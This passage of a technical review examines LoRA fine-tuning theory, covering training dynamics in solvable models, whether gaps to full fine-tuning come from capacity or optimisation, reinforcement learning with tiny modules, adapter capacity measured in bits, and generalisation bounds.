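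The argument that training avoids spurious solutions is informal. Kim, Kim and Ryu reason that training starts at zero, close to a small global minimiser, and that weight decay favours low rank. They cite a theorem that noisy training with weight decay can jump from high-rank to lower-rank solutions but not back, which holds only for deep linear networks. They also prove that if X converges, its direction is within ε of a matrix of rank at most

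b·log(ε/4) / log(1 − ηλ),

where b is the batch size. With b = 16, η = 0.001, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 5.9 million, while the rank of BA never exceeds r. The bound therefore says nothing about LoRA at ordinary settings.

The experiments give more direct support. On SST-2 with rank 8 and λ = 0.01, training from the usual start reached a low-rank solution with a small norm. When both factors started at large random values, training stalled at a solution with high rank, a large norm and poor test accuracy. Smaller random values did not lead to such solutions. These results fit the theory, but a stalled run does not prove that a local minimum exists. Large factors make the loss sharply curved, so an unsuitable learning rate could have contributed to the stall.

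### Following training in solvable models

In some simple models, theorists can follow training from the start instead of only classifying its possible end points. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear base model W₂W₁ that fits its pretraining target perfectly. The new target differs from the old one by ρuvᵀ, where u and v are a pair of singular vectors of the old target and ρ is the size of the change. Fine-tuning therefore only has to change the strength of a direction that the base already uses. Each weight matrix has its own LoRA module, and both modules train together in the limit of very small steps. A starts with small entries of typical size σ.

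Training must first leave the saddle at the origin. Let p₁ and p₂ be the singular values of W₁ and W₂ in the relevant direction, with p₂ larger than p₁. The useful part of the module on W₁ grows at the rate ρp₂, because W₂ amplifies its effect, while the module on W₂ grows at the slower rate ρp₁. The module on W₁ soon dominates, and its factors line up with the required direction. The loss then falls exponentially until it reaches a level determined by σ.

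A smaller σ gives the useful direction more time to outgrow the others, so the factors align better and the final loss is lower. The extra time grows only like log(1/σ), so starting close to the saddle adds relatively little training time. If A starts with the correct singular vectors, the loss can become arbitrarily small, but this requires knowing the target in advance. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a LoRA module on the last layer of ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. Training and evaluation losses fell as they reduced the standard deviation of A's initial values from 1.0 to 0.025.

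Dayi and Chen study a nonlinear model in which the weight change may be too large for the kernel approximation. A two-layer network with p neurons and n Gaussian inputs has to learn a rank-one change to its first layer. The change adds the same input direction u to every neuron's weights, with signs that vary between neurons. Stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples trains an estimate of u, while the output-side factor stays fixed at random signs. If the base neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal, about np⁴/ε⁴ steps are enough for the squared cosine between the estimate and u to reach 1 − ε, even when the change is comparable in size to the base weights.

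Half of the random starts point the wrong way, and Dayi and Chen suggest restarting those with the opposite sign. Their proof also requires u to be orthogonal to all the weight vectors of the base, so fine-tuning in their model adds a direction that the network did not use before, whereas in the model of Xu and colleagues it adjusts an existing one. Dayi and Chen show that several global minima can exist without orthogonality. They also show that a good base can make optimisation much easier, by constructing networks that fine-tuning learns in a number of steps roughly proportional to n, while a broad class of methods needs far more computation or accuracy to learn them from scratch.

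### When strong pretraining slows LoRA down

A better base can also make the last part of the task slower to learn. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, consider a target that depends on the input only through its component along a unit vector v. The base has learned the weight vector μv, where μ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of pretraining. LoRA adds b·a, where b is a number and a is a unit vector that starts in a random direction.

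For a linear network, the behaviour depends only on b and the overlap m = a·v. In the limit of small steps, they follow

db/dt = (1 − μ)m − b and dm/dt = (1 − μ)b(1 − m²).

At the start both b and m are close to zero. Each grows in proportion to the other, multiplied by the remaining error 1 − μ. Strong pretraining weakens this signal, but the term −b stays the same, because adding a vector in an almost random direction mostly creates new error. The time that training needs to leave this search phase is about (τ/2)·log n for n inputs, with

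τ = (1 + √(1 + 4(1 − μ)²)) / (2(1 − μ)²).

As μ approaches 1, τ grows like 1/(1 − μ)². The table gives the values for n = 1,000, with time measured as the learning rate times the number of steps.

| μ | Starting squared error | τ | Time to leave the search phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.8 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 101 | 349 |

Raising the learning rate cannot make up for a difference this large, because the curvature in b is 1 for every μ. The strongly pretrained model still starts with an error of 0.01, which the weakly pretrained model reaches only after its own search phase. Strong pretraining is therefore a disadvantage only when the target error is below 0.01.

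In the model of Xu and colleagues, the early growth rate, ρp₂, also falls when less remains to be learned, but in proportion to the remaining change rather than its square. The other model has the square because it keeps a at unit length. If a could start very small, the term −b would at first be negligible. The factor p₂ has the opposite effect, since larger base weights speed up training.

Nonlinear networks mostly show the same slowdown. Nwemadji and colleagues find it for the erf and sigmoid functions, and for ReLU once μ exceeds about 0.2. For some polynomial activation functions, the early signal vanishes at a particular μ, and training gets stuck in the search phase. Training first on squared labels and then on the original ones removes this obstacle for the odd polynomials they examine.

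They also fine-tuned small vision transformers from checkpoints saved at different stages of pretraining. The table shows accuracy in percent, with new-task accuracy measured after 100 epochs of LoRA.

| Pretraining and new task | Checkpoint | Pretraining task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST letters, then FashionMNIST | 2 | 87.52 | 78.97 |
| | 5 | 91.13 | 80.24 |
| | 100 | 93.30 | 77.49 |
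| CIFAR-10, then SVHN | 50 | 73.10 | 40.33 |
| | 100 | 75.26 | 37.46 |
| | 200 | 76.02 | 35.63 |

Later checkpoints did adapt less well, but it is unclear whether the theory explains why. The theory predicts a delay before rapid progress. From the last EMNIST checkpoint, accuracy on the new task reached 76.91% after 20 epochs and gained only 0.58 points in the next 80, which looks more like a lower final accuracy than a delay. The old and new tasks also differed considerably, so the base may have become too specialised, whereas in the theory pretraining points exactly in the right direction.

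Strong pretraining can improve the final solution even where it slows optimisation. Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, calculate the test error at the minimiser of a rank-one LoRA problem but do not analyse the training dynamics. In the linear version of their model, errors in the pretrained weights act like additional noise in the fine-tuning data, whose variance grows with the squared distance between the pretrained and correct weights. In the cases they studied with fresh fine-tuning data, better pretraining lowered the test error or reduced the number of examples needed to reach a given error.

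## Whether the gap to full fine-tuning comes from optimisation or from capacity

When a LoRA module does worse than full fine-tuning, either it lacks the capacity to represent the change the task needs, or training doesn't find that change (an optimisation problem). On very large datasets, most of the gap seems to come from a lack of capacity. On small datasets, a high-rank module usually matches full fine-tuning. The clearest remaining difference appears with large batches and comes from optimisation.

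The two explanations predict different things when researchers change the set-up.

| Change | If capacity is the limit | If optimisation is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rank | The gap shrinks | The gap may stay the same |
| More training data | The gap opens once the data exceed the capacity | No such threshold |
| Larger batches | Little effect | The gap can grow |
| Better settings at the same rank | The gap stays | The gap shrinks |

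The first row is the weakest test because a low rank can slow training even when a good low-rank solution exists, as Jang and colleagues suspected in their linearised experiments. A learning rate that suits one rank can also be wrong for another. The most informative experiments therefore tune every condition separately.

### What a given rank can represent

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, ask which models LoRA can reach at all, and leave out optimisation and generalisation. Their simplest case is a linear base that multiplies its input by L square matrices in turn. Let E be the target matrix minus the product of these L matrices. If every layer has a module of rank r, and certain matrices are invertible, the smallest possible error in the largest singular value is

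σ_{rL+1}(E),

the singular value of E with number rL + 1. The ranks of the layers therefore add up. If E has rank 100, ten layers with rank-10 modules can reproduce the target exactly, while a single layer would need rank 100.

The proof splits the change in the product into L terms, one per module. Each term has rank at most r, so the whole change has rank at most rL and can't come closer to E than the best approximation of that rank. Because the frozen matrices are invertible, one can choose each module so that its term equals an assigned piece of this approximation.

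For networks with ReLU functions, Zeng and Lee also train the biases. Large biases keep the ReLUs of some layers permanently active, so several frozen layers act together as one linear layer. LoRA can then turn almost any base into any shallower network of the same width if

r ≥ width × (target depth / base depth).

A base with four layers of width 16 needs rank 8 to reproduce a target network with two layers, even if the base has random weights. When the base is much deeper than the target, the modules have only about twice as many parameters as the target.

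For transformers without skip connections, a LoRA rank of half the embedding size is enough to match any target model of the same size. With 4096 dimensions, a module of that rank (2048) has 16.8 million parameters, exactly as many as the matrix it adapts, so LoRA saves no parameters in this worst case. LoRA can work at rank 8 only because the models people want from fine-tuning are close to the base model, and in the theorems the required rank falls as the difference between base and target becomes simpler.

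These are existence results, so they don't guarantee that training finds the solutions. In small experiments with linear networks, gradient training matched the factors that Zeng and Lee constructed, and it did better than those factors in ReLU networks at low rank. But Zeng and Lee conclude from further experiments that current LoRA training algorithms might be suboptimal.

### A gap that grows with the data

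The best-known evidence that LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics in two ways. Instruction tuning used 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, or 103 million tokens of mathematics. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. They put LoRA modules on all the transformer's weight matrices and tuned the learning rates of LoRA and full fine-tuning separately.

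The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics. The scores for ranks 16 and 64 come from the fourth pass through the data, and the other scores are the best from each run.

| Training | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instructions | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics, instructions | – | 62.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
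| Code, continued pretraining | – | – | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | – | – | 20.3 | 29.3 |

For instruction tuning, LoRA at rank 256 closed the gap on code and nearly closed it on mathematics. In continued pretraining, rank 256 did not close the gap, which widened as the data grew. On code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. If the gap comes from a lack of capacity, we would expect it to shrink with rank and grow with data, as it did here.

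Biderman and colleagues also examined how full fine-tuning changes the weights during continued pretraining on code. After only 0.25 billion tokens, the number of directions needed to capture 90% of a change's squared size was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it rose with more training. But adding small random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spectrum, so many of these directions may not be useful. Biderman and colleagues accept that low-rank solutions may exist that full fine-tuning doesn't find. Kim, Kim and Ryu's experiments make this more plausible, because a nuclear-norm penalty reduced updates of nearly full rank to a handful of directions.

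Part of their evidence concerns optimisation. At rank 256, setting α to 512 worked much better than 256 or 32 at all the learning rates they tried. α doesn't affect which updates a module can represent, so the difference can't come from capacity. The choice of α may also explain why some earlier studies saw no benefit from higher ranks. They kept α fixed, which shrinks the update as the rank grows under the usual α/r scaling.

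### Tuned runs from rank 1 to rank 512

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published a broader comparison. The company sells fine-tuning, so it has a commercial interest in cheap modules that work well. But its experiments test the two explanations more directly than earlier ones did, because they vary rank and data size widely and search for the best learning rate in every condition.

The lab trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, including a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. For supervised training, it used Tulu3, a set of instruction-following examples, and part of OpenThoughts3, a set of worked reasoning problems. Each run passed through the data once at a constant learning rate. Instead of test scores, the lab measured loss per token, which gives smoother curves.

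At high ranks, LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve, with loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank modules followed this curve at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Even at high rank, the match was imperfect with a 1-billion-parameter model, where LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other.

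The late separation is strong evidence for a capacity limit, because low-rank modules that were simply harder to train should have lagged from the beginning. However, the loss of a module that had run out of capacity kept falling, but more slowly. Capacity and optimisation are therefore harder to separate near the limit, because a lack of capacity also slows training.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. A fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8, with the same dependence on model width for both methods. Biderman and colleagues had found a similar ratio. Anyone who reuses a full fine-tuning learning rate will therefore train LoRA far too slowly and may wrongly attribute the result to a lack of capacity.

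Nobody has explained why the best learning rate for LoRA is about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A simple calculation by Thinking Machines Lab predicts a ratio of the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4096 and α = 32. The ratio also seems to depend on the length of the run. The effective learning rate rises during training because changes in A have more effect as B grows. In runs of under about 100 steps, a ratio of 15 seemed to work better than 10, though the lab calls this evidence preliminary.

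### The penalty for large batches

On a subset of 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, increasing the batch size hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. The gap between the two was small at a batch size of 32 and shrank during training. At large batch sizes it persisted, and raising the rank did not reduce it.

If capacity were the problem, more of it should have helped, and such a small dataset is unlikely to exceed the capacity of a high-rank module. Thinking Machines Lab therefore attributes the penalty to the product BA, which seems harder to optimise on these data than the full matrix. The experiment doesn't establish why. Larger batches leave fewer steps for the same data, which may hurt LoRA because it needs several steps before A starts to move away from its random initial values. The penalty matters little in practice, because both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches.

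The choice of layers also matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 modules on the attention matrices (0.25 billion parameters) did clearly worse than rank-128 modules on the feed-forward matrices (0.24 billion), despite having slightly more parameters. Adding attention modules to the feed-forward modules brought no further gain.

Capacity could explain some of this difference. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that, at an equal number of parameters, modules on feed-forward matrices stored 1.5 times as much information as modules on attention matrices, and more than four times as much on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. But Thinking Machines Lab saw attention-only modules learn more slowly even on very little data, where neither kind should run out of capacity. It suggests an explanation based on the kernel regime, in which the gradients of all trained weights determine how a step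 on one example affects another, and the layers with the most weights contribute most. If a module leaves out these layers, its training departs from full fine-tuning at the first step.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Thinking Machines Lab used a policy gradient method, in which each answer changes the weights by

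advantage × ∇ log p(answer),

where the advantage is the answer's reward minus the average reward of other answers to the same problem. Given the model and its training history, the gradient of log p doesn't depend on the unknown rule that assigns rewards. Only the advantage carries information about that rule. If it can take K values, one answer provides at most log₂ K bits, or about one bit when answers are simply right or wrong.

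The lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most

10,000 × 32 × 1 = 320,000 bits.

On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 module on every weight matrix already has 3 million parameters, nearly ten times that number. In supervised training, by contrast, each token of an answer provides about one bit, so a thousand-token answer provides about a thousand times as much information.

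The experimental results were consistent with this estimate. On the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, a rank-1 module on Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise. With Qwen3-8B on the larger and harder DeepMath set, LoRA at different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves when each used its best learning rate. By the same count, the lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the 5.3 million answers used to train that model carry at most 5.3 million bits.

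The count alone could not have shown this, because it limits only what training can learn about the reward. A module with enough parameters might still be unable to represent the weight change that the task needs. The count also applies only to policy gradients. A method that trained the model to predict its environment could learn far more from each answer.

### Modules with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the module much further. LoRA can't go below rank 1, which on Qwen2.5-7B still means 2.5 million parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses

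W0 + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V hold the leading singular vectors and values of W0, and the Pᵢ are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training changes only the u numbers vᵢ, which many layers can share. The update is linear in these numbers, so the optimisation problems of a product of two trained factors disappear, as they do when A is fixed.

Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same parameter counts. The reinforcement learning run generated 90,000 answers, four for each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. Thirteen 16-bit parameters can hold at most 208 bits, so an estimate of one bit per answer greatly overstates what the module had to store.

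The size of this gain is uncertain because of the baseline. A second set of experiments, with harder training problems, takes its scores for the untrained model and for full fine-tuning from earlier work. In this set, the untrained model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters adds only 3.6 points. The average over six mathematics tests is more informative. The number of trained parameters is in brackets.

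| Model | Untrained | Very small module | Larger module | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 46.9 (129,024) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 54.6 (100,352) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 55.0 (100,352) | 59.5 |

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, training 196 parameters gave less than a third of the improvement, and training 100,352 gave 80%. Capacity can therefore limit reinforcement learning too, though at parameter counts far below those of ordinary LoRA.

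Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. *Bits That Count* supports this idea by measuring the generalisable information a model learns in training. When training brings out an existing ability, a few bits from a single example can produce much of the model's best performance. The measure gives a different result when training teaches a new ability.

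The base model matters for the same reason. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Thinking Machines Lab chose Llama for its first experiments to avoid this complication.

The comparison with supervised training mixes the effect of the training method with that of the data, because the supervised runs learned from solutions that the model had not written. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. But there is separate evidence that supervised training uses up a module's capacity faster. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, supervised training stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy. It also stored most of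 the content of secrets planted in the data, which reinforcement learning did not store.

Optimisation affects even these tiny modules. TinyLoRA scored lower when it used more than two singular directions of W0, although the number of trained parameters stayed the same. The learning rate also has to change with module size. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) calculates that an Adam step moves each layer's small matrix by about η·r·√u, so larger modules would move faster at a shared learning rate. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at every size.

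### Reinforcement learning on agent tasks

All these results come from mathematics. In November 2026, the model platform Hugging Face applied LoRA to agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Introducing harness adapters* (2026) presents its modules for Qwen3.8-27B, which are LoRA modules despite their name. Hugging Face made each module for one harness, the program that gives the model its tools and runs its commands, and trained it inside that harness by reinforcement learning.

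The model solved 39% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 without the module and 55% with it, while the average number of tokens per task fell from 2,900 to 1,500, according to passages quoted in らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026). On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems, the score rose from 39.2% to 64.7%, according to 林's *Hugging Face推微調技術 開源模型解題率飆破六成* (2026).

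These gains are large, and they extend the case for small modules in reinforcement learning beyond mathematics. But they are measured against the untrained base, so they don't show whether full fine-tuning would have gained more. The halved token count suggests that part of what the model learned was to use its harness efficiently, which should need less capacity than storing new knowledge.

### Measuring capacity in bits

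To predict when a module will run out of room, one needs its capacity and the size of the data in the same unit. The number of bits needed to encode a text x with a language model is

−Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | earlier tokens),

which is the training loss added up over all tokens. Thinking Machines Lab puts typical data at about 1 bit per token and cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. The figure for the data is an upper limit, because it measures what a model would need to memorise every token. Learning the patterns that help on new data should take less.

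Two groups measured the capacity of LoRA itself in 2026. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that an adapter can store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a small model and 2.0 to 2.5 on Qwen2.5. A rank-16 module on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

Engram, a company that trains models for individual users, describes a similar method in *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026). It generates synthetic datasets that need exactly N bits under the base model, trains a module on them and converts the fall in loss into bits stored. In one run, a rank-6 module on a single feed-forward layer stored 6.67 of 6.75 kilobytes, or 98.8%, after 3,981 steps. The company reports that capacity per parameter falls as rank rises, and that its measurements accurately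 predict the rank that real datasets need.

The product form accounts for a small part of such a decline, because its rescaling symmetry makes r² of the r(d + k) parameters redundant. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, this is 0.1% of the parameters at rank 8 and 3% at rank 256. A larger decline would need another cause, which could lie in the network or in the training.

Both methods measure how much a training run stored in the module, so neither measures capacity independently of optimisation. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, the measurements were still changing by a few percent each time the training length doubled. A better optimiser might store more in the same module.

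### Applying the bit counts to the measured gaps

We can use these estimates to check how much of the gap in Biderman and colleagues' experiments could be due to limited capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, their modules could hold about 80 million bits at rank 16, 320 million at rank 64 and 1.3 billion at rank 256.

Continued pretraining on code used 20 billion tokens, or up to 20 billion bits, which is about 16 times what the rank-256 LoRA module could hold. The 7 billion weights trained in full fine-tuning could hold about 14 billion bits, which is also less than the total but far more than the module could hold. Limited capacity is therefore a good explanation for this gap, and it fits the fact that the gap widened with more data.

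The mathematics instruction data contain at most about 103 million bits of information. A rank-64 update can store three times as much, and it scored within two points of full fine-tuning.

The results on code instructions fit less well. At 73 million tokens, rank 64 should have had four times the capacity it needed, yet it scored 8 points below full fine-tuning. The penalty for large batches can't explain the gap either, because that penalty did not depend on rank, and here rank 256 closed the gap. The module may not have reached 2 bits per parameter in only four passes through the data. The task may also need more than 64 directions in some layers, even if they take few bits to describe, or there may be a good rank-64 solution that training did not find.

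One could test the last possibility by replacing the trained rank-256 update with its best rank-64 approximation and continuing training from there. If the result matched full fine-tuning, rank 64 would be enough for the task, and the missing 8 points would be due to optimisation.

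## Whether training a small module improves generalisation

A module with few trained parameters can't store much about its training examples, so it should overfit less, meaning it should learn fewer patterns that hold in those examples but not in new data. This reasoning gives valid bounds on the generalisation gap, but for LoRA modules of the usual size the bounds are too loose to rule anything out. In experiments, smaller modules sometimes do better on new data and sometimes worse. The size and direction of the weight change seem to matter more than the number of trained parameters.

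### A bound from the number of stored bits

Zhu and colleagues, whose experiments favoured training B over training A, also bound the generalisation gap, using a 2017 result by Xu and Raginsky. The bound depends on the mutual information I between the training set and the trained module, which measures how much the module reveals about the training set.

If someone chose a module without looking at the n training examples, its training loss would equal its expected loss on new data, apart from random fluctuations. The result assumes that the loss on one example is sub-Gaussian, which means that it strays from its average no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any loss between 0 and 1 satisfies this with σ = ½. Training can exploit the fluctuations, but only as far as I allows. For every positive λ, the average gap satisfies

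gap ≤ I/λ + λσ²/(2n).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2nI)/σ, which gives

gap ≤ √(2σ²I/n).

The mutual information I is at most the number of bits in the trained parameters times ln 2, which converts bits to natural units. With q bits per parameter, this bound is rdq·ln 2 when only B is trained and r(d + k)q·ln 2 when both factors are. A fixed random A₀ adds nothing because it does not depend on the data.

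The table applies this to one 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, with 16 bits per parameter, 10,000 examples and σ = ½.

| Trained | Parameters | Bound on the gap | Examples needed for a bound of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 32,768 | 4.3 | 180,000 |
| A and B | 65,536 | 6.0 | 360,000 |
| The whole matrix | 16,777,216 | 96 | 93 million |

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap cannot exceed 1, so all three bounds are vacuous. They are even looser for a real module, because it adapts many matrices.

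### What the ordering of the bounds is worth

The bounds still order the methods. For a square matrix, the bound for training B alone is smaller than the bound for training both factors by a factor of √2 at the same rank, and equal to it if B alone is trained at twice the rank. However, a smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller generalisation gap. For a square matrix, the bound is also the same whether A or B is trained alone, so it can't explain why the two perform differently.

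Some experiments agree with this order. Zhu and colleagues consistently found a smaller gap between training and test accuracy when they trained one factor instead of two. They also trained vision models on images in one style and tested them on others, a change of distribution that the bound does not cover. At rank 8, training only B gave 75.8% accuracy on the unfamiliar styles of the VLCS collection, compared with 56.4% for LoRA, and 77.7% on Office-Home, compared with 74.5%. On the PACS collection, LoRA was more accurate, with 75.6% against 72.6%.

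Cadenhead and colleagues derive similar bounds for many LoRA variants, but when they adapted a vision transformer to CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning had the smallest generalisation gap of all the methods, even though it trains the most parameters. It also had the worst test accuracy. A small gap is therefore a poor goal by itself, because a model that does equally badly on training and test data has no gap.

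### A bound for a single run

The bound of Zhu and colleagues concerns an average over many training sets and many random draws of the fixed factor, whereas most people train once. Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, prove a bound for a single run with one random fixed factor. It covers fully connected networks whose trained entries stay below a fixed limit. If p is the number of trained parameters, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

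gap ≤ 4·min{1, 6√(pK/n)} + √(8·log(2/(1 − √(1 − δ)))/n),

where K grows with the depth of the network and the logarithm of the weight sizes. Since p is proportional to the rank, the bound grows like √(r/n), apart from logarithmic factors. It holds for every network the module can represent, and so for every training algorithm.

This generality makes the bound even looser than the first one. Even with K = 1, the bound for the 32,768 parameters of B in the example above falls below 1 only after about 19 million examples.

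Kratsios and colleagues also give a lower bound, which they say matches their upper bound in its dependence on the sample size n. Their theorem as printed guarantees only that the largest gap between expected and training error exceeds 1/n with high probability, but the example behind it supports the stronger rate of 1/√n. In that example, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the correct output is always 0. A network that returns its input has an expected error of ½. Its training error is the share of ones among the n training inputs, which typically differs from ½ by about 1/(2√n), or 0.005 for 10,000 examples.

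A network fixed in advance would show the same fluctuation, so this limit reflects sampling noise rather than overfitting. The limit also doesn't depend on the rank, so it isn't evidence that the gap grows like √r. The proof assumes that B is random and stays fixed while A is trained, which is the opposite of the usual choice.

### Bounds that use the compressed size

Counting every stored bit is wasteful if a shorter description of the trained model exists. Suppose that someone can compress the model to C bits, that the training set has m independent examples, and that the loss varies over a range Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

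expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ·√((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

Few models have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the training data by chance. When Δ = 1, the main term is the same as in the first bound, except that C·ln 2 replaces I.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) applies this idea to fine-tuning. It trains only a vector w with few entries and sets the weights to θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the pretrained weights and P is a fixed random matrix. The resulting generalisation bound depends on the number of entries in w, not on the size of the model. Larger pretrained models need fewer entries for the same performance, so their bounds are tighter. However, the bound applies only to models trained this way, not to models fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

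TinyLoRA also trains only a short vector, so a similar bound can apply to it. For its 13 parameters (208 bits) and 7,500 training problems, with δ = 0.05, the formula limits the difference between the error rates on new and training problems to about 0.10. With 120 parameters the limit is 0.30. For a rank-1 LoRA module with 2.5 million parameters it is 43, which is useless because error rates can't differ by more than 1. Any setting chosen by looking at the results would add a few bits. The guarantee fails if the base model was pretrained on the same problems, as Qwen may have been.

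In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for generative language models. Their method, SubLoRA, combines LoRA with a random subspace, so a short vector w generates the factors. They used it to pretrain GPT-2 models from random weights, then rounded and compressed w. Each document counts as one example. The loss in bits per token has no upper limit, so they mixed the model's predictions with random guessing to bound it. The table shows their results for the smallest GPT-2. The error is the share of next tokens that the model's first guess gets wrong.

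| | SubLoRA | LoRA only | Subspace only | Ordinary training | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the error (%) | 96.41 | 100 | 96.52 | 100 | 99.99 |
| Bound on bits per token | 12.12 | 13.09 | 14.59 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured bits per token | 10.53 | 11.21 | 13.85 | 4.35 | – |

SubLoRA's bounds prove that the model does better than random guessing on new documents, so it has learned something that generalises. But this model is poor and often writes ungrammatical text. Ordinary training produces by far the best model, even though its bound is the worst.

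Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtain bounds for much better models by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so the proof uses martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. For LLaMA2-70B at 2 bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root in the formula is only about 0.2, and the bound is non-vacuous. However, it covers only the model's predictions of next tokens redrawn after contexts from the training data, not its predictions in new contexts.

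### Compressing a module after training

These bounds raise the question of how many bits a trained module needs. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, look for the smallest compressed file that keeps 90% of a LoRA module's improvement on held-out data. For a fixed length of training, this size grew with the number of distinct training examples. The same datasets needed different numbers of bits on different base models, and their order from fewest bits to most also changed. A module's rank and parameter count are therefore poor guides to how much it has learned.

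Compressing a trained module can also improve it. David and colleagues trained a module for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions paired with the right final answers but with worked solutions from other questions. Training lowered accuracy on GSM8K from the base model's 77.6% to 23.7%. Heavily compressing the module then raised accuracy to 82.9%.

The number of bits explains only part of this apparently strong support for small modules. Keeping a single direction of the update gave 81.4% accuracy at 1 bit per value and 39.6% at 16 bits. Scaling down the 16-bit version recovered most of the difference, so much of the harm came from an update that was too large. If applying a fraction x of the update changes performance by roughly a·x − ½c·x², with a and c positive, then any positive fraction below 2a/c beats the base, but the full update may do worse than the base.

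When David and colleagues compressed modules of different ranks to one direction and 1 bit each, the modules trained at higher rank recovered more. Training a small module from the start was therefore not equivalent to training a larger one and compressing it.

### Why a very small rank can help

Excess risk, the expected loss on new data minus the lowest achievable loss, allows a fairer comparison with full fine-tuning. Unlike the generalisation gap, it includes the extra loss from using a module that is too small for the task.

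*LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds cases in linear regression where LoRA has lower excess risk than full fine-tuning, both with more examples than unknowns and with fewer. It predicts that LoRA can do better when the difference between the pretraining task and the new task is effectively low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of it. A very small rank can then improve test accuracy even though it limits what the model can represent.

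A worked example shows why. According to Ma's *LoRA Fine-Tuning as Reduced-Rank Regression in Frozen-Feature Models*, LoRA on a final linear layer is exactly a rank-limited regression on the base model's errors. Suppose the layer has 100 uncorrelated inputs and 100 outputs, all with unit scale, and is trained on 10,000 examples with noise of variance 1 in each output. The required weight change has one singular value of 1 and ten of 0.05. If training finds the best fit at each rank, the excess risk is approximately as follows.

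| Rank | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| 0 (no fine-tuning) | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 11 | 0.35 |
| 100 (full fine-tuning) | 1.00 |

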